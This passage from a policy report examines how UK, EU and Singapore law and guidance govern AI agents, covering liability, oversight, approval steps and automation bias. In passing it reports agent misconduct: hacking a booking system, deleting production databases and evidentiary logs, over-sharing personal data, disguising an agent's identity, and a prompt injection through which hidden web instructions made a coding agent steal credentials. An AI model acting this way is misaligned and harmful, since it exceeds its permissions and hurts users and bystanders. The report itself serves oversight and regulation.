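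This is a good argument against applying the full duty to groceries and train tickets, but it is much weaker for loans, investments and medical care, where one biased choice can cost thousands of pounds or damage someone's health. For ordinary shopping, a narrower rule would provide most of the protection. Sellers could pay the agent's maker, but the payment must not affect what the agent chooses or what it reveals about the user. A regulator could test this by giving the agent the same requests with the commissions switched on and off, and comparing its choices.

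Loyalty to the user also needs limits. One agent allegedly hacked a booking system to get an Australian man into a full fitness class. This served its user, but somebody else lost a place.

### Shops and banks that refuse agents

KBY Technologies cites a report in The Register that Amazon has blocked outside shopping agents from its main site, Walmart lets them in through its own gateway, and United Airlines bans transactions by unauthorised AI bots.

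In November 2025 Amazon also sued Perplexity, an AI search company whose Comet browser includes an agent that can shop from a user's Amazon account. Amazon alleged that the agent was disguised as an ordinary Chrome browser and kept using the site after Amazon told Perplexity to stop. Perplexity argued that a user's agent should have the same access as the user.

In March 2026 a federal judge in California granted a preliminary injunction barring Perplexity's Comet from password-protected parts of Amazon. She found that Amazon was likely to win because Comet had permission from its users, but not from Amazon, to enter their accounts. A federal appeals court then put the injunction on hold while it considered Perplexity's appeal. Neither order was a final decision in the case.

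An earlier case, *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), supports Amazon's position. The same appeals court held that a company had broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act by continuing to enter Facebook accounts after Facebook told it to stop, even though the account holders had agreed to the access. Zweifel-Keegan doubts that criminal hacking laws apply to agents as broadly as consumer law does. But intent is easier to show here than in the Hugging Face intrusion, because Perplexity knew that Amazon objected.

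Amazon has a fair claim to know who is using its site, because an agent that hides its identity makes fraud harder to detect. But Amazon also sells advertising in its search results, which is unlikely to influence an agent that goes straight to the cheapest suitable product. It would be reasonable to let a shop block agents that hide their identity or ignore its security rules. A ban on every agent that compares prices seems to protect the shop more than its customers, and a dominant shop might have to justify it under competition law.

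Some UK banks are also moving to block personal agents. They have a stronger case than shops, because a bank may have to refund a payment that its customer did not authorise, and it can't always tell whether the customer, her agent or a thief gave the instruction. The FCA leaves firms room to refuse, asking them to consider whether to accept payments instructed by an agent, or made from a digital wallet that an agent controls, and what liabilities they would take on.

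But a general block stops agents that identify themselves and misses those that pass for the customer, so it encourages agents to be disguised. Loosemore proposes checking an agent's signature and permission when it has them, and limiting risky actions whoever seems to be taking them. A bank could cap the amount, ask the customer to reconfirm an unusual payment, and send her a receipt with a way to challenge the payment. These measures would still work if an attacker had hijacked the agent.

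Authorisation could also help an honest agent gain access to a customer's bank account. If a company is authorised to start payments for customers, UK payment rules allow a bank to refuse it access only for justified reasons related to unauthorised or fraudulent access. An agent's maker that obtained this authorisation would have a better claim to access than one whose agent used the customer's password.

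### Who pays for a mistaken payment?

UK law protects people who pay by card or bank transfer, but legislators wrote most of the rules for human payers. The washing machine example shows where these rules fit agents poorly.

| What goes wrong | Who is likely to pay |
|---|---|
| The user approves the machine and then changes her mind | The user, though she can usually cancel an online purchase of goods within 14 days of delivery |
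| The agent buys two machines without asking | Unclear: the bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment, but may argue that she authorised it by giving the agent her card |
| Hidden instructions on a web page trick the agent into sending a bank transfer to a fraudster | Unclear: banks must refund many victims of such scams, up to £85,000, but the scheme assumes that the fraudster deceived a person |
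| The shop never delivers | The shop, and for a single item costing over £100 and up to £30,000, usually the credit card company too |

Even the last row is less certain if the agent pays from its own wallet, because the credit card company's liability depends on a link between the card, the buyer and the shop. Using the wallet may break that link.

The user could also claim against the agent's maker for failing to provide its service with reasonable care, but few people would take a company of Meta's size to court over a £400 machine. It would be better for the bank to refund the user first, then recover the money from the maker if the agent had exceeded its recorded permission. In the case of the two machines, a recorded permission for "one washing machine, at most £400" would make the dispute quick to settle.

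Losses from scams are harder to allocate because several companies could have prevented them. The agent's maker can make it harder to trick, the customer's bank can question a payment to a stranger, and the fraudster's bank can close the fraudster's account. The refund scheme already splits the cost equally between the two banks. Requiring the agent's maker to pay a share would give it a reason to invest in better defences and give banks less reason to block agents altogether.

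## European Union law: the AI Act and product liability

British regulators are mostly applying existing law to agents. The European Union has also passed a statute specifically about AI, the AI Act of 2024, which sets out what companies must do before and during an AI system's use. Compensation falls mainly under other laws, including a new Product Liability Directive that covers products reaching the market after 9 December 2026. Legislators drafted both laws before agents were widely used.

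### Duties by role and by risk

The AI Act divides duties among companies by role. It calls a developer a "provider". According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, a "deployer" is any person or organisation using an AI system under its authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. Someone who asks a personal agent to buy a washing machine therefore has no duties under the Act. A company outside Europe may have duties, because the Act also covers systems whose output people use in the EU.

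The AI Act sets duties mainly according to what a system is for. It bans a few practices, imposes detailed duties on "high-risk" systems, and imposes light ones on most others. A system is high-risk if it is a certain kind of regulated product or a safety component of one, or if its developer intends it for a sensitive use listed in an annex, such as hiring, education, credit or policing.

Suppose a parcel company in Rotterdam uses an agent to rank 2,000 applicants for 40 warehouse jobs and send rejections to 1,700 of them. This agent is high-risk because the annex lists the filtering of job applications. The rebooking agent that misread "tomorrow" is not, even if it runs on the same model, because travel bookings are not on the list. The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) points out that a powerful model does not by itself make an agent high-risk.

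It makes sense to treat hiring more strictly, because a biased screening agent can keep someone out of work and applicants have no say in which software an employer uses. But the EU's categories are a poor guide to how much an agent can do by itself. A screening agent is high-risk even if it only gives a recruiter a ranked list and changes nothing outside the company. The rebooking agent can spend a customer's money and cancel a stranger's booking, yet few duties apply to it. The coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database would probably not have been high-risk either.

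Even in hiring, the Act makes an exception for narrow procedural tasks, such as converting CVs to a single format. The exception does not cover an agent that profiles applicants.

### What the deployer of a high-risk agent must do

Article 26 sets out most of the parcel company's duties. The company must use the agent according to the developer's instructions. If those instructions say the agent is unreliable on applications written in Polish, the company should have a person read those applications instead. If the company controls the agent's input data, it must also make sure the data is relevant and representative enough for the agent's purpose.

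The company must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*. Support has to include time, because checking 1,700 rejections at 30 seconds each takes just over 14 hours, and a recruiter with one free afternoon would approve most of them unread. Authority means she can overrule the agent without justifying the delay to her manager each time.

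The company must also monitor the agent as the instructions describe. If the company has reason to think that the agent endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, for example because the agent rejects almost every woman over 50, it must stop using the agent and alert the developer and the authorities. If the company controls the agent's automatic logs, it must keep them for at least six months.

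Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system on them at work, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. Another paragraph of the same article requires the company to tell people when such a system makes or assists decisions about them, which covers outside applicants who are not yet workers. A rejected applicant may also have a right to an explanation of the agent's role in the decision.

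The duties in Article 26 cover monitoring, logging and stopping an agent, but not correcting its past decisions. If a faulty agent rejected 200 suitable applicants, Article 26 would not require the company to reconsider them. It also does not require the company to limit the agent's access to what its task needs (least privilege), unless the developer's instructions say to do so.

The Act's main sanction is a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, although the lower figure applies to smaller companies. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) points out that the Act gives individuals no right to sue. An applicant can complain to an authority, but she can claim compensation only under another law that the company broke. The paper also notes that the Act's fundamental rights assessment, in which a deployer must identify in advance who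 might be harmed and how, is required of public bodies and lenders but not of most private employers.

### The duty to disclose AI

The rebooking agent's developer does have a duty under Article 50 to design the agent so that people who interact with it directly know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The notice must be clear and come no later than the first interaction.

The EU places this duty on the developer, whereas the CMA expects the business that deals with the customer to give the notice. The EU's approach is efficient when one software firm supplies hundreds of travel companies, because the firm can build the notice once. A travel company that builds its own agent must provide the notice itself.

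It is less clear what the guesthouse owner should be told, because it is debatable whether the single email she received from the agent counts as direct interaction. Developers must also mark AI-generated text in a form that software can detect, but an invisible mark would not tell her that an AI wrote the email.

### When the duties apply

Most of the high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU postponed them because the technical standards that explain how to comply were late. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) made this change. It entered into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. The disclosure duty kept its original date, according to another law firm, COBALT. The official text of the amendments confirms these dates.

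| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Developers and deployers support their staff's understanding of AI | 2 February 2025, in a weaker form since 27 July 2026 |
| Developers make sure people know they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 |
| Developers mark AI-generated content | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems that were already on the market |
| Developers and deployers meet the high-risk duties for listed uses, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 |
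| Developers and deployers meet the high-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The parcel company therefore has almost a year before Article 26 applies to its screening agent, and possibly much longer. High-risk systems that reach the market before the deadline are exempt until their design changes significantly, and the exemption covers deployers as well as developers. It applies to every copy of the same type and model, so a developer that sells its first copy on 1 December 2027 can keep selling the unchanged product afterwards. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline, 2 August 2030.

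This exemption makes sense for a machine that stays the same for ten years, but developers update agents every few months, and it is uncertain which updates count as a significant change in design. Replacing the underlying model probably should count. If so, however, a developer could avoid the high-risk duties by keeping an older, less reliable model, contrary to the Act's purpose.

In the meantime, EU data protection law generally gives applicants the right not to have software alone make decisions that seriously affect them. Sending 1,700 rejections without human review is therefore already risky for the parcel company.

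### When a deployer becomes a provider

A deployer takes on the developer's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. AAIF gives the example of an agent that summarises internal documents. Connecting it to hiring records and asking it to rank applicants changes its use and potentially its legal class.

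The new duties are much heavier than a deployer's. They include putting the system through a conformity assessment before use, drawing up a declaration of conformity, attaching the CE mark, and registering the system (Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*). A small company that has repurposed a bought agent may not know how the agent's model was trained or tested.

The 2026 amendments partly address this problem. The original developer must now cooperate with the company that has taken over its role by providing enough technical documentation, explaining the system's known limitations and failures, and giving access for testing. But a developer has no such duty if it has clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. An employer that ignored this restriction and used the system for hiring would have to assess it without a right to the necessary information,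 so in practice it should not use that system for hiring.

### Agents without a fixed purpose

Under the Act, a system's intended purpose is the use that its developer specifies in the instructions, sales material and technical documents. This definition works well for a product sold as a CV screener, but less well for a general office agent. An employee can have the same agent book a trip and, an hour later, rank CVs without installing anything, and may not realise that the second task has legal consequences.

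Gardhouse and colleagues report that, under draft Commission guidelines of 19 May 2026, a general-purpose system would count as high-risk unless its developer explicitly excluded high-risk uses in all relevant materials. A disclaimer would not be enough if those materials showed that such uses were feasible and reasonably foreseeable. For example, a developer that advertised its agent to personnel departments could not avoid the high-risk class by banning use in hiring in its terms. Without this rule, such a ban could keep a capable agent out of the high-risk class even if thousands of employers used it for hiring.

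The guidelines would help decide which company carries the duties. If the developer does not exclude hiring from the agent's permitted uses, it must meet the high-risk requirements. If it properly excludes hiring and an employer uses the agent for it anyway, the employer may become the provider. A careful developer would also train its agent to refuse to rank applicants, and a careful employer would block the agent from accessing its recruitment files, since neither can rely on every employee to read the terms.

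Classification will remain difficult even with better guidance. In a 2023 study cited by Gardhouse and colleagues, experts examined 106 uses of AI and could not conclusively classify nearly 40% of them. An agent that trains staff on the job is one unclear case, because the annex covers vocational training institutions and an ordinary employer may not count as one.

The 2026 amendments also contain a rule that depends less on declared purpose. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that create sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems intended for this and systems that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images and lack reasonable safeguards. The legislators' examples of safeguards include training the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse. Legislators could similarly ban the supply of agents that can foreseeably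 delete customers' data and lack reasonable safeguards against it. Reasonable safeguards would be harder to define for deletion, because users often want an agent to delete data.

### Misuse and human oversight

AI agents fall within the Act. In November 2025 the lawmaker Sergey Lagodinsky questioned whether its definition of an AI system covered agents' autonomous actions, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission’s preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question*. According to the law firm Steptoe, the Commission considers the existing definitions sufficient. Gardhouse and colleagues agree that the definitions cover most agents, but argue that the Act's duties suit agents badly.

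One concern Gardhouse and colleagues raise is misuse, in which a criminal uses an agent to carry out an attack or hijacks somebody else's. In one case they describe, hidden instructions on a website led Google's coding agent Antigravity to steal a user's credentials and code. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist such manipulation, but its examples are mostly attacks on training data, models or single inputs. Gardhouse and colleagues worry about plans whose individual steps look innocent, as when an adviser slowly steers its user towards bad investments. They also point out that deployers have no general duty to anticipate new kinds of misuse.

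The AI Act's cybersecurity requirement covers any attempt by an unauthorised person to alter a system's use by exploiting its weaknesses. This includes hidden instructions, even though the Act's examples don't name them, because the examples are not a complete list. The larger gap is that the requirement applies only to high-risk systems, and a coding agent usually isn't one.

The Act places separate duties on developers of the most advanced models, regardless of how customers use those models. These developers must assess and reduce serious risks, including cyberattacks and loss of human control, and protect their models from theft. It is sensible to give them some of the burden, since a laboratory can make every agent built on its model harder to hijack. The Act excludes research and testing before a product reaches the market, except tests in real-world conditions. OpenAI's unreleased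 research model might therefore have been outside the Act until its agents left the sandbox, and perhaps afterwards.

Gardhouse and colleagues find a similar gap in oversight. Developers of high-risk systems must design them so that people can understand, override and stop them. Developers may also specify measures for the deployer to carry out, but Gardhouse and colleagues think the Act does not clearly require the deployer to do so. The deployer's explicit duties are to appoint competent people, monitor the system and suspend it if a risk appears.

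The text of the Act suggests that deployers must implement the oversight measures. The developer's instructions must describe these measures, and Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the instructions. The same article lets the deployer organise its own staff and resources to implement the measures, which would make little sense if implementing them were optional. If the instructions require a recruiter to approve each rejection, the parcel company should have to comply. However, its duty is then only as strong as the instructions, and a developer competing for customers may prefer to demand little of them.

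Oversight would still be difficult under a better reading of the Act. A high-risk system must have a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe state. The PocketOS deletion happened too quickly for most people to notice a problem, let alone stop it. Stopping the rebooking agent after it had emailed the guesthouse would not have restored the reservation. For actions like these, oversight has to come beforehand, through an approval step or a limit on access. The Act is flexible enough to allow this but does not explicitly mention it.

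Gardhouse and colleagues also point to companies that supply an agent's tools but are neither its developer nor its deployer. Railway, which carried out PocketOS's deletion command without delay, is an example. For high-risk systems, the Act requires the developer and such suppliers to agree in writing on information and technical help. For other systems, it leaves the matter to ordinary contracts, which in PocketOS's case put most of the loss on the customer.

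Enforcement depends on national authorities and on the Commission's AI Office, which supervises most systems whose developer also made the underlying model. In late 2025 the Office had about 125 staff for all its work, while METR, which concentrates on the risks of advanced agents, had 30. The Office can require companies to supply information, but it needs staff with the expertise to know what to request.

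### Strict liability for defective software

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) lists the Product Liability Directive among at least half a dozen laws that agent developers must consider alongside the AI Act. The directive imposes strict liability, so an injured person must prove a defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but not carelessness. It replaces a 1985 directive, which still governs older products. Under the 1985 directive, it was disputed whether software counted as a product.

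The new directive makes clear that software, including AI systems, is a product whether it runs on a laptop or in the cloud. It exempts free and open-source software unless someone supplies it as part of a business.

Liability falls on the manufacturer, which can be the company that developed the agent or one that sells it under its own name. The developer of the underlying model can also be liable if the model is a defective component. A travel company counts as a manufacturer if it builds its own agent, but not if it only uses one it bought. A company also counts as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies someone else's product and then supplies it or puts it into use. A liable company cannot exclude or cap this liability in its terms.

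A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning after release. A manufacturer that still controls its product through updates can be liable for a defect that an update introduces, or for failing to supply an update needed for safety.

Suppose a man in Lyon asks a new personal agent to free up space on his laptop, and it deletes twelve years of family photographs. He has no access to the developer's logs, but if he presents enough evidence to make his claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence it holds, while protecting trade secrets. If the developer refuses, the court must presume that the agent was defective.

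The court must also presume a defect if the claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary use, or that the agent broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent such damage. If technical complexity still makes the case excessively difficult to prove, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The developer can rebut each of these presumptions.

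These rules make a claim easier to prove than one in negligence, but a company can disclose only the records it has kept. Claimants generally have three years to sue. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs applies only to high-risk systems, and the photograph agent is not one, so its developer may have lawfully deleted the records before the man in Lyon found a lawyer.

The developer could also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This defence depends on what was generally known, not on what the developer knew. After the deletions at Replit and PocketOS, it would be hard to argue that nobody knew an agent might delete the wrong files. Member states may also restrict the defence.

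### Which losses count

Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for certain kinds of damage. It covers death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, except the product itself and property used only for work, and the loss of data that the owner does not use professionally. The directive therefore excludes most of the harms that agents have caused or might cause in the earlier examples.

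| Harm | Covered by the directive? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An agent deletes a family's photographs | Yes | The data is private |
| An agent sends a clearance firm to the wrong flat, and a tenant loses her furniture | Yes, if a defect in the agent caused it | The property is private |
| The Lisbon customer misses her sister's wedding | No | She suffered no injury and no damage to property or data |
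| The guesthouse has an empty room | No | The loss is purely financial |
| PocketOS loses its customers' bookings | No | The data is professional |
| An agent rejects an applicant because of her sex | No | Discrimination does not count as damage by itself |
| A fraudster tricks a personal agent into sending him money | No | The loss is purely financial |

Even the man in Lyon may recover little. He can claim the cost of restoring his photographs, but if nobody can restore them, his loss is mostly sentimental, and whether he can be compensated for that depends on national law.

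There is a case for excluding purely financial losses from strict liability. One faulty update could cause millions of them, and a small software company that had not been careless could face claims far larger than its income. But agents mostly handle money, bookings and records, so strict liability will seldom cover the harms they are most likely to cause. Strict liability will matter more as agents begin to control medical devices, cars and household robots.

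### What remains for national law

The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, which would have made it easier to bring claims based on fault. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some circumstances, presumed that a company's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year.

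The withdrawal matters most to people like the rejected applicant. A court order to disclose the screening agent's records could have shown why it ranked her so low. Under EU discrimination law, once she establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the employer must prove that there was none. But those facts are hard to find. In *Meister* (2012), the EU's Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant had no right to learn whether the employer had hired someone else, though a court could consider the employer's refusal to disclose any information.

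The proposal would have done less for the guesthouse owner. The rebooking agent is not high-risk, so the disclosure rule would not have applied, and the proposal let each country decide which losses qualify for compensation. French law generally requires anyone whose fault causes a loss to compensate for it, even if it is purely financial, while German negligence law mainly protects interests such as health and property. If a careless company's agent mistakenly cancelled rooms at guesthouses in Strasbourg and in Kehl, across the Rhine, the French owner would have a realistic claim and the German owner probably would not.

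## Singapore's framework: duties as an internal programme

Few of the AI Act's duties apply to the rebooking agent. Singapore has no equivalent statute, but its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, from the government agency IMDA, offers guidance on managing agents whatever their purpose. Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, launched the framework at Davos on 22 January 2026. According to her ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), the framework is for organisations that buy agents as well as those that build them.

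IMDA issued version 1.5 of the framework in May, after receiving comments from more than 60 companies, and updated it on 5 June. Compliance is voluntary, but companies remain legally accountable for what their agents do (Conventus Law, *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*). Stricter rules may follow. In October a minister told parliament that existing regulations and guidelines already apply to agents and that the government was reviewing how to strengthen them (Tan, 2026, *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards*). The government was also studying stronger safeguards for high-risk uses (CNA, 2026, *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses*).

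### Limiting risk in advance

The first of the framework's four parts covers deciding whether a task suits an agent. IMDA separates the damage a mistake could do from the chance of making one. The damage depends on how much error the business can tolerate, whether the agent sees sensitive data, whether it can change records, and how easily someone can reverse the changes. Mistakes are more likely when the agent plans its own steps, the task is complex, or several agents work together. A connection to outside systems affects both damage and likelihood, because an agent can leak data through it and pick up hidden instructions from it.

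The rebooking agent is high-risk on most of these factors. It can see passport details, it chooses its own steps, and nobody can reverse the ticket exchanges it makes.

In one of the framework's case studies, Dayos, a Singapore software company, turned such factors into rules for its IT help desk. It scored every type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review it. An agent now handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the repair. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

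Dayos considers the first group safe because every action in it is reversible and a reviewer regularly audits a sample. But reversing an action does not always undo its consequences. If the agent resets a password for an impostor, Dayos can reset it again, but the impostor may already have read a year of somebody's email.

After choosing a task, the company limits what the agent can reach. IMDA recommends least privilege and prefers limits built into the system over instructions in a prompt. Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, uses built-in limits for an agent that runs its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that limits which employee records the agent may use and how much it may transfer. The hardware blocks anything outside those terms, so the agent's reasoning cannot override them.

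IMDA also wants each agent to have its own verifiable identity, which the company issues and tracks centrally. Permissions should expire, and nobody should be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves. The identity should be tied to a supervising agent, a human user or a department. This is too loose, because tying it to a department or another agent leaves no named person to contact when something goes wrong. GovTech, which builds Singapore's digital public services, is developing a better version for government agencies that records their agents and the officers responsible for them, according to AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026).

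### People, tests and users

The second part of the framework divides responsibility inside the company. Senior managers decide which uses to permit, product teams build and test the agent, security staff protect it, and employees who use it report problems. IMDA also tells companies to check how their contracts with suppliers divide obligations and, where there are gaps, to reconsider whether the risk is tolerable. This advice is useful for a company as small as PocketOS, which could not have renegotiated Railway's terms but could have limited what its agent was able to destroy.

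IMDA also calls for people to approve high-stakes and irreversible actions, as well as unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. Users can add their own limits, for instance by asking to approve any purchase above a certain amount.

The third part covers technical controls, of which testing is the most demanding. Testers should check the whole task, including whether the agent called the right tools in the right order, because an agent can reach the right answer while breaking the rules. Google and Singapore's government ran this kind of test on an agent that filled in applications for social assistance. In a significant number of cases, the agent included personal details that the application did not need. Its recorded reasoning showed that it sometimes treated these details as relevant, or treated all the information it had as required.

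The same test also needs repeating, because an agent may handle identical requests differently. Suppose the rebooking agent misreads "tomorrow" in 5% of requests sent just after midnight. A single test would probably miss the fault, but 60 tests would have about a 95% chance of revealing it.

A company should limit the first release of even a well-tested agent. GovTech first gave its coding agents only to its own employees, for low-risk systems, and without connections to outside tools. It is now extending them to other agencies and plans to include contractors later. Once an agent is running, the company should monitor it, keep logs that nobody can delete, and review any change of model as seriously as the original release.

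The fourth part concerns users. Customers should know that they are dealing with an agent, what it can do, how it uses their data, and which person to contact if it malfunctions or they dislike a decision. IMDA also suggests asking users to double-check everything the agent tells them. This is sensible advice, but the Air Canada and Google decisions suggest it will not do much to excuse the company.

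Employees need training as well, partly because they may forget how to do the work themselves. A travel company can switch off its agent safely only if enough of its staff still know how to rebook a passenger.

### A policy for the rebooking agent

The travel company could use these recommendations to write a policy like the following. The names and figures are invented.

| Action | Rule | Limit |
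|---|---|---|
| Read bookings, fare rules and flight times | Allowed | Only for the customer who is logged in |
| Hold a seat | Allowed | One per passenger, free of charge, for up to two hours |
| Exchange a ticket that allows further free changes | Allowed | Same route, no extra cost, arrival within 12 hours of the original time |
| Use the last free change, or book a more expensive flight | Customer approves | Staff must also approve if the extra cost is over £200 |
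| Change or cancel a hotel room | Customer approves | One standard message, which gives the hotel a staff telephone number |
| Pay a refund | Staff approve | Only to the card that paid |
| Change a passenger's name, delete records or alter its own permissions | Forbidden | The agent's login does not allow it |

The company also needs rules for the people around the agent.

| Part of the policy | What it requires |
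|---|---|
| Owner | Helen Marsh, head of customer service, or the duty manager at night |
| Log | The customer's words and their time, the dates the agent inferred, the flights it found, each approval request and reply, and every change it made. The agent cannot edit the log, and the company keeps it for six years, the usual time limit for a contract claim in England |
| Stop | The duty manager can cancel the agent's login with one command. The system does so by itself after three complaints in an hour. Staff take over unfinished bookings |
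| Remedy | A person replies within 30 minutes. The company pays for replacement travel, and compensates any hotel that loses a booking by mistake, without asking anyone to prove fault |

Under this policy, the agent would still have misread the Lisbon customer's message. It would have held a seat on the Sunday flight and asked her, "Arrive in Lisbon at noon on Sunday? This uses your last free change." She would have seen the wrong day and corrected it while the Saturday seat was still for sale, and the guesthouse would have heard nothing.

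Holding a seat is the most useful of the allowed actions because it removes most of the risk that the seat will sell while the customer decides. The policy's drawback is that a customer who falls asleep before replying may lose the hold.

The company should also release the agent in stages. Staff could approve every change for the first month, then let the agent carry out the allowed actions during the day, and add night-time requests only after it has passed repeated tests on them.

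### The allied agencies' advice

On 1 May 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency announced guidance on agents, written jointly with the US National Security Agency and the cyber security agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom (CISA, 2026). *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) is intended for governments, operators of critical infrastructure and industry.

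Their advice overlaps heavily with IMDA's. They too recommend least privilege, a separate identity for each agent, gradual release, constant monitoring, and human approval for high-impact or hard-to-reverse actions. In one of their examples, an agent that installs security patches has permission to write to every file. An employee outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent deletes logs that an investigator would need as evidence.

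The six agencies are much more cautious than IMDA about which tasks to give an agent. They say organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and should first consider whether they could simplify or drop a repetitive task. IMDA asks companies to weigh the risk and decide how much they can tolerate, and its case studies include payroll and recruitment. By the agencies' standard, the travel company should probably not let an agent exchange tickets, but it could let the agent search for flights and use a fixed workflow for the exchange.

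Only the search requires judgement. Once the customer has picked a flight, a workflow can exchange the ticket as well as an agent can, so she would lose little under the agencies' approach. She would lose more in tasks such as chasing a disputed refund, where each step depends on the last reply.

The agencies also insist that designers or operators, never the agent itself, decide when an agent needs approval. The Lisbon case shows why, since an agent that asks only when it is unsure would not have asked about the date. Nothing suggests that it doubted its reading of "tomorrow". Training a model to pause is still a worthwhile addition to fixed approval points.

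The agencies are mainly concerned with attackers, and their security advice is more detailed than IMDA's. For example, they want an agent to prove its identity again before every privileged action, and a person to review any request to delete logs. IMDA says more about ordinary users.

Neither document includes a duty to compensate anyone. IMDA's contact points are for users, so a guesthouse owner who receives a false cancellation might have no one to call. The travel company's policy therefore goes beyond both documents by including a remedy and a telephone number for hotels. These additions rest on the moral argument that a company should repair the harm its agent does to customers and outsiders.

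### How well do people supervise agents?

An approval step works only if the person approving pays attention and is willing to disagree. IMDA warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system too much, especially one that has worked well before.

Dratsch and colleagues measured this bias among doctors in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). They asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists assessed about 80% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 45%.

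The radiologists were choosing a category on a scale, which is harder than checking a date, and no patient's treatment depended on their answers. The figures are therefore a poor guide to how many mistakes a travel clerk would miss, but they are good evidence against assuming that a qualified person will catch every mistake the agent makes.

Rare mistakes are especially easy to miss. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools in images that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

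Mistakes by a good agent are rarer still. On the invented figures used earlier to cost the approval step, at least 16 of the rebooking agent's 4,000 risky actions a year would be harmful, or about 1 in 250. A clerk who reviewed all 4,000 would see about 11 requests a day and a harmful one roughly every three weeks. Adding more approvals would make each one less effective. If she had to review all 200,000 rebookings, she would see about 550 requests a day, of which 1 in 10,000 would be harmful.

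Frequent warnings also cause fatigue. Doctors who prescribe by computer receive automatic warnings about allergies and dangerous drug combinations, and a 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of these warnings. Overriding them was often correct, because many were irrelevant, but the habit makes it easier to dismiss an important one.

This is a strong reason to ask the customer instead of a clerk where possible. The customer sees one request, while a clerk sees eleven a day, and she knows when the wedding is. But she may be tired and in a hurry, and she does not know the company's fare rules. The policy is therefore to ask her about her own plans and to ask staff about refunds and large costs.

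### Making approval work

The January version of the framework called on companies to train reviewers and audit their work, but gave few details. Version 1.5 adds measures of how often reviewers reject or change the agent's proposals and how quickly they respond.

The rejection rate is hard to interpret. IMDA says a low rate may be a sign of rubber-stamping, but even a perfect reviewer would reject only about 0.4% of the rebooking agent's risky actions. It could take months to distinguish that reviewer from one who approves everything. Response times are more useful, because a reviewer who approves a rebooking in one second cannot have compared the two itineraries.

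A more direct test is to plant mistakes, as airports do when they add images of fictional weapons to screeners' X-rays. The travel company could slip 50 false requests a year into the queue that staff approve, block them from taking effect, and count how many staff catch. Approval is a real safeguard if they catch 45, but the company needs another one if they catch only 15. Planting mistakes may also keep reviewers alert by making mistakes less rare.

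IMDA also recommends keeping the approval request short and making the risk clear, perhaps with a confidence score. The score could do harm, because an agent can be confident and wrong, and a reviewer who sees "96% confident" may stop checking. Tencent's coding agent explains complex commands in plain language, including their side effects, which gives the reviewer something to judge. For a rebooking, the ticketing system could show the old and new arrival dates side by side. The dates should come from the system's records, because an explanation written by the agent may repeat its mistake.

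The best remedy for approval fatigue is to ask for approval less often. GovTech let developers run its coding agents in sandboxes, where the agents can carry out some commands without constantly asking for approval. The seat hold in the travel company's policy works similarly, because the agent can do something useful without being able to do much damage.

### Do companies follow the framework?

Version 1.5 includes 14 case studies from companies and public bodies, and IMDA's own study of OpenClaw, an open-source agent. These studies show that organisations can put measures such as tiers, spending ceilings and staged release into practice. They are weaker evidence that the framework changed what anyone did. The organisations chose what to submit, several of them sell AI products, and none reports how much harm its guardrails prevented. GovTech began its staged release in October 2025, three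 months before the framework came out, so the framework partly describes what careful organisations were already doing.

Independent testing could provide better evidence. On 14 October IMDA launched a kit for testing agents that builds on the framework, after consulting more than 20 companies that deploy or test agents, including Amazon, Google and Singtel (Chee (2026), in *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents*). The kit covers how an agent reached its result and whether it stayed within its permissions. IMDA also announced the first five companies accredited to test AI systems for others. A deployer that pays for such a test still chooses whether to publish the result.

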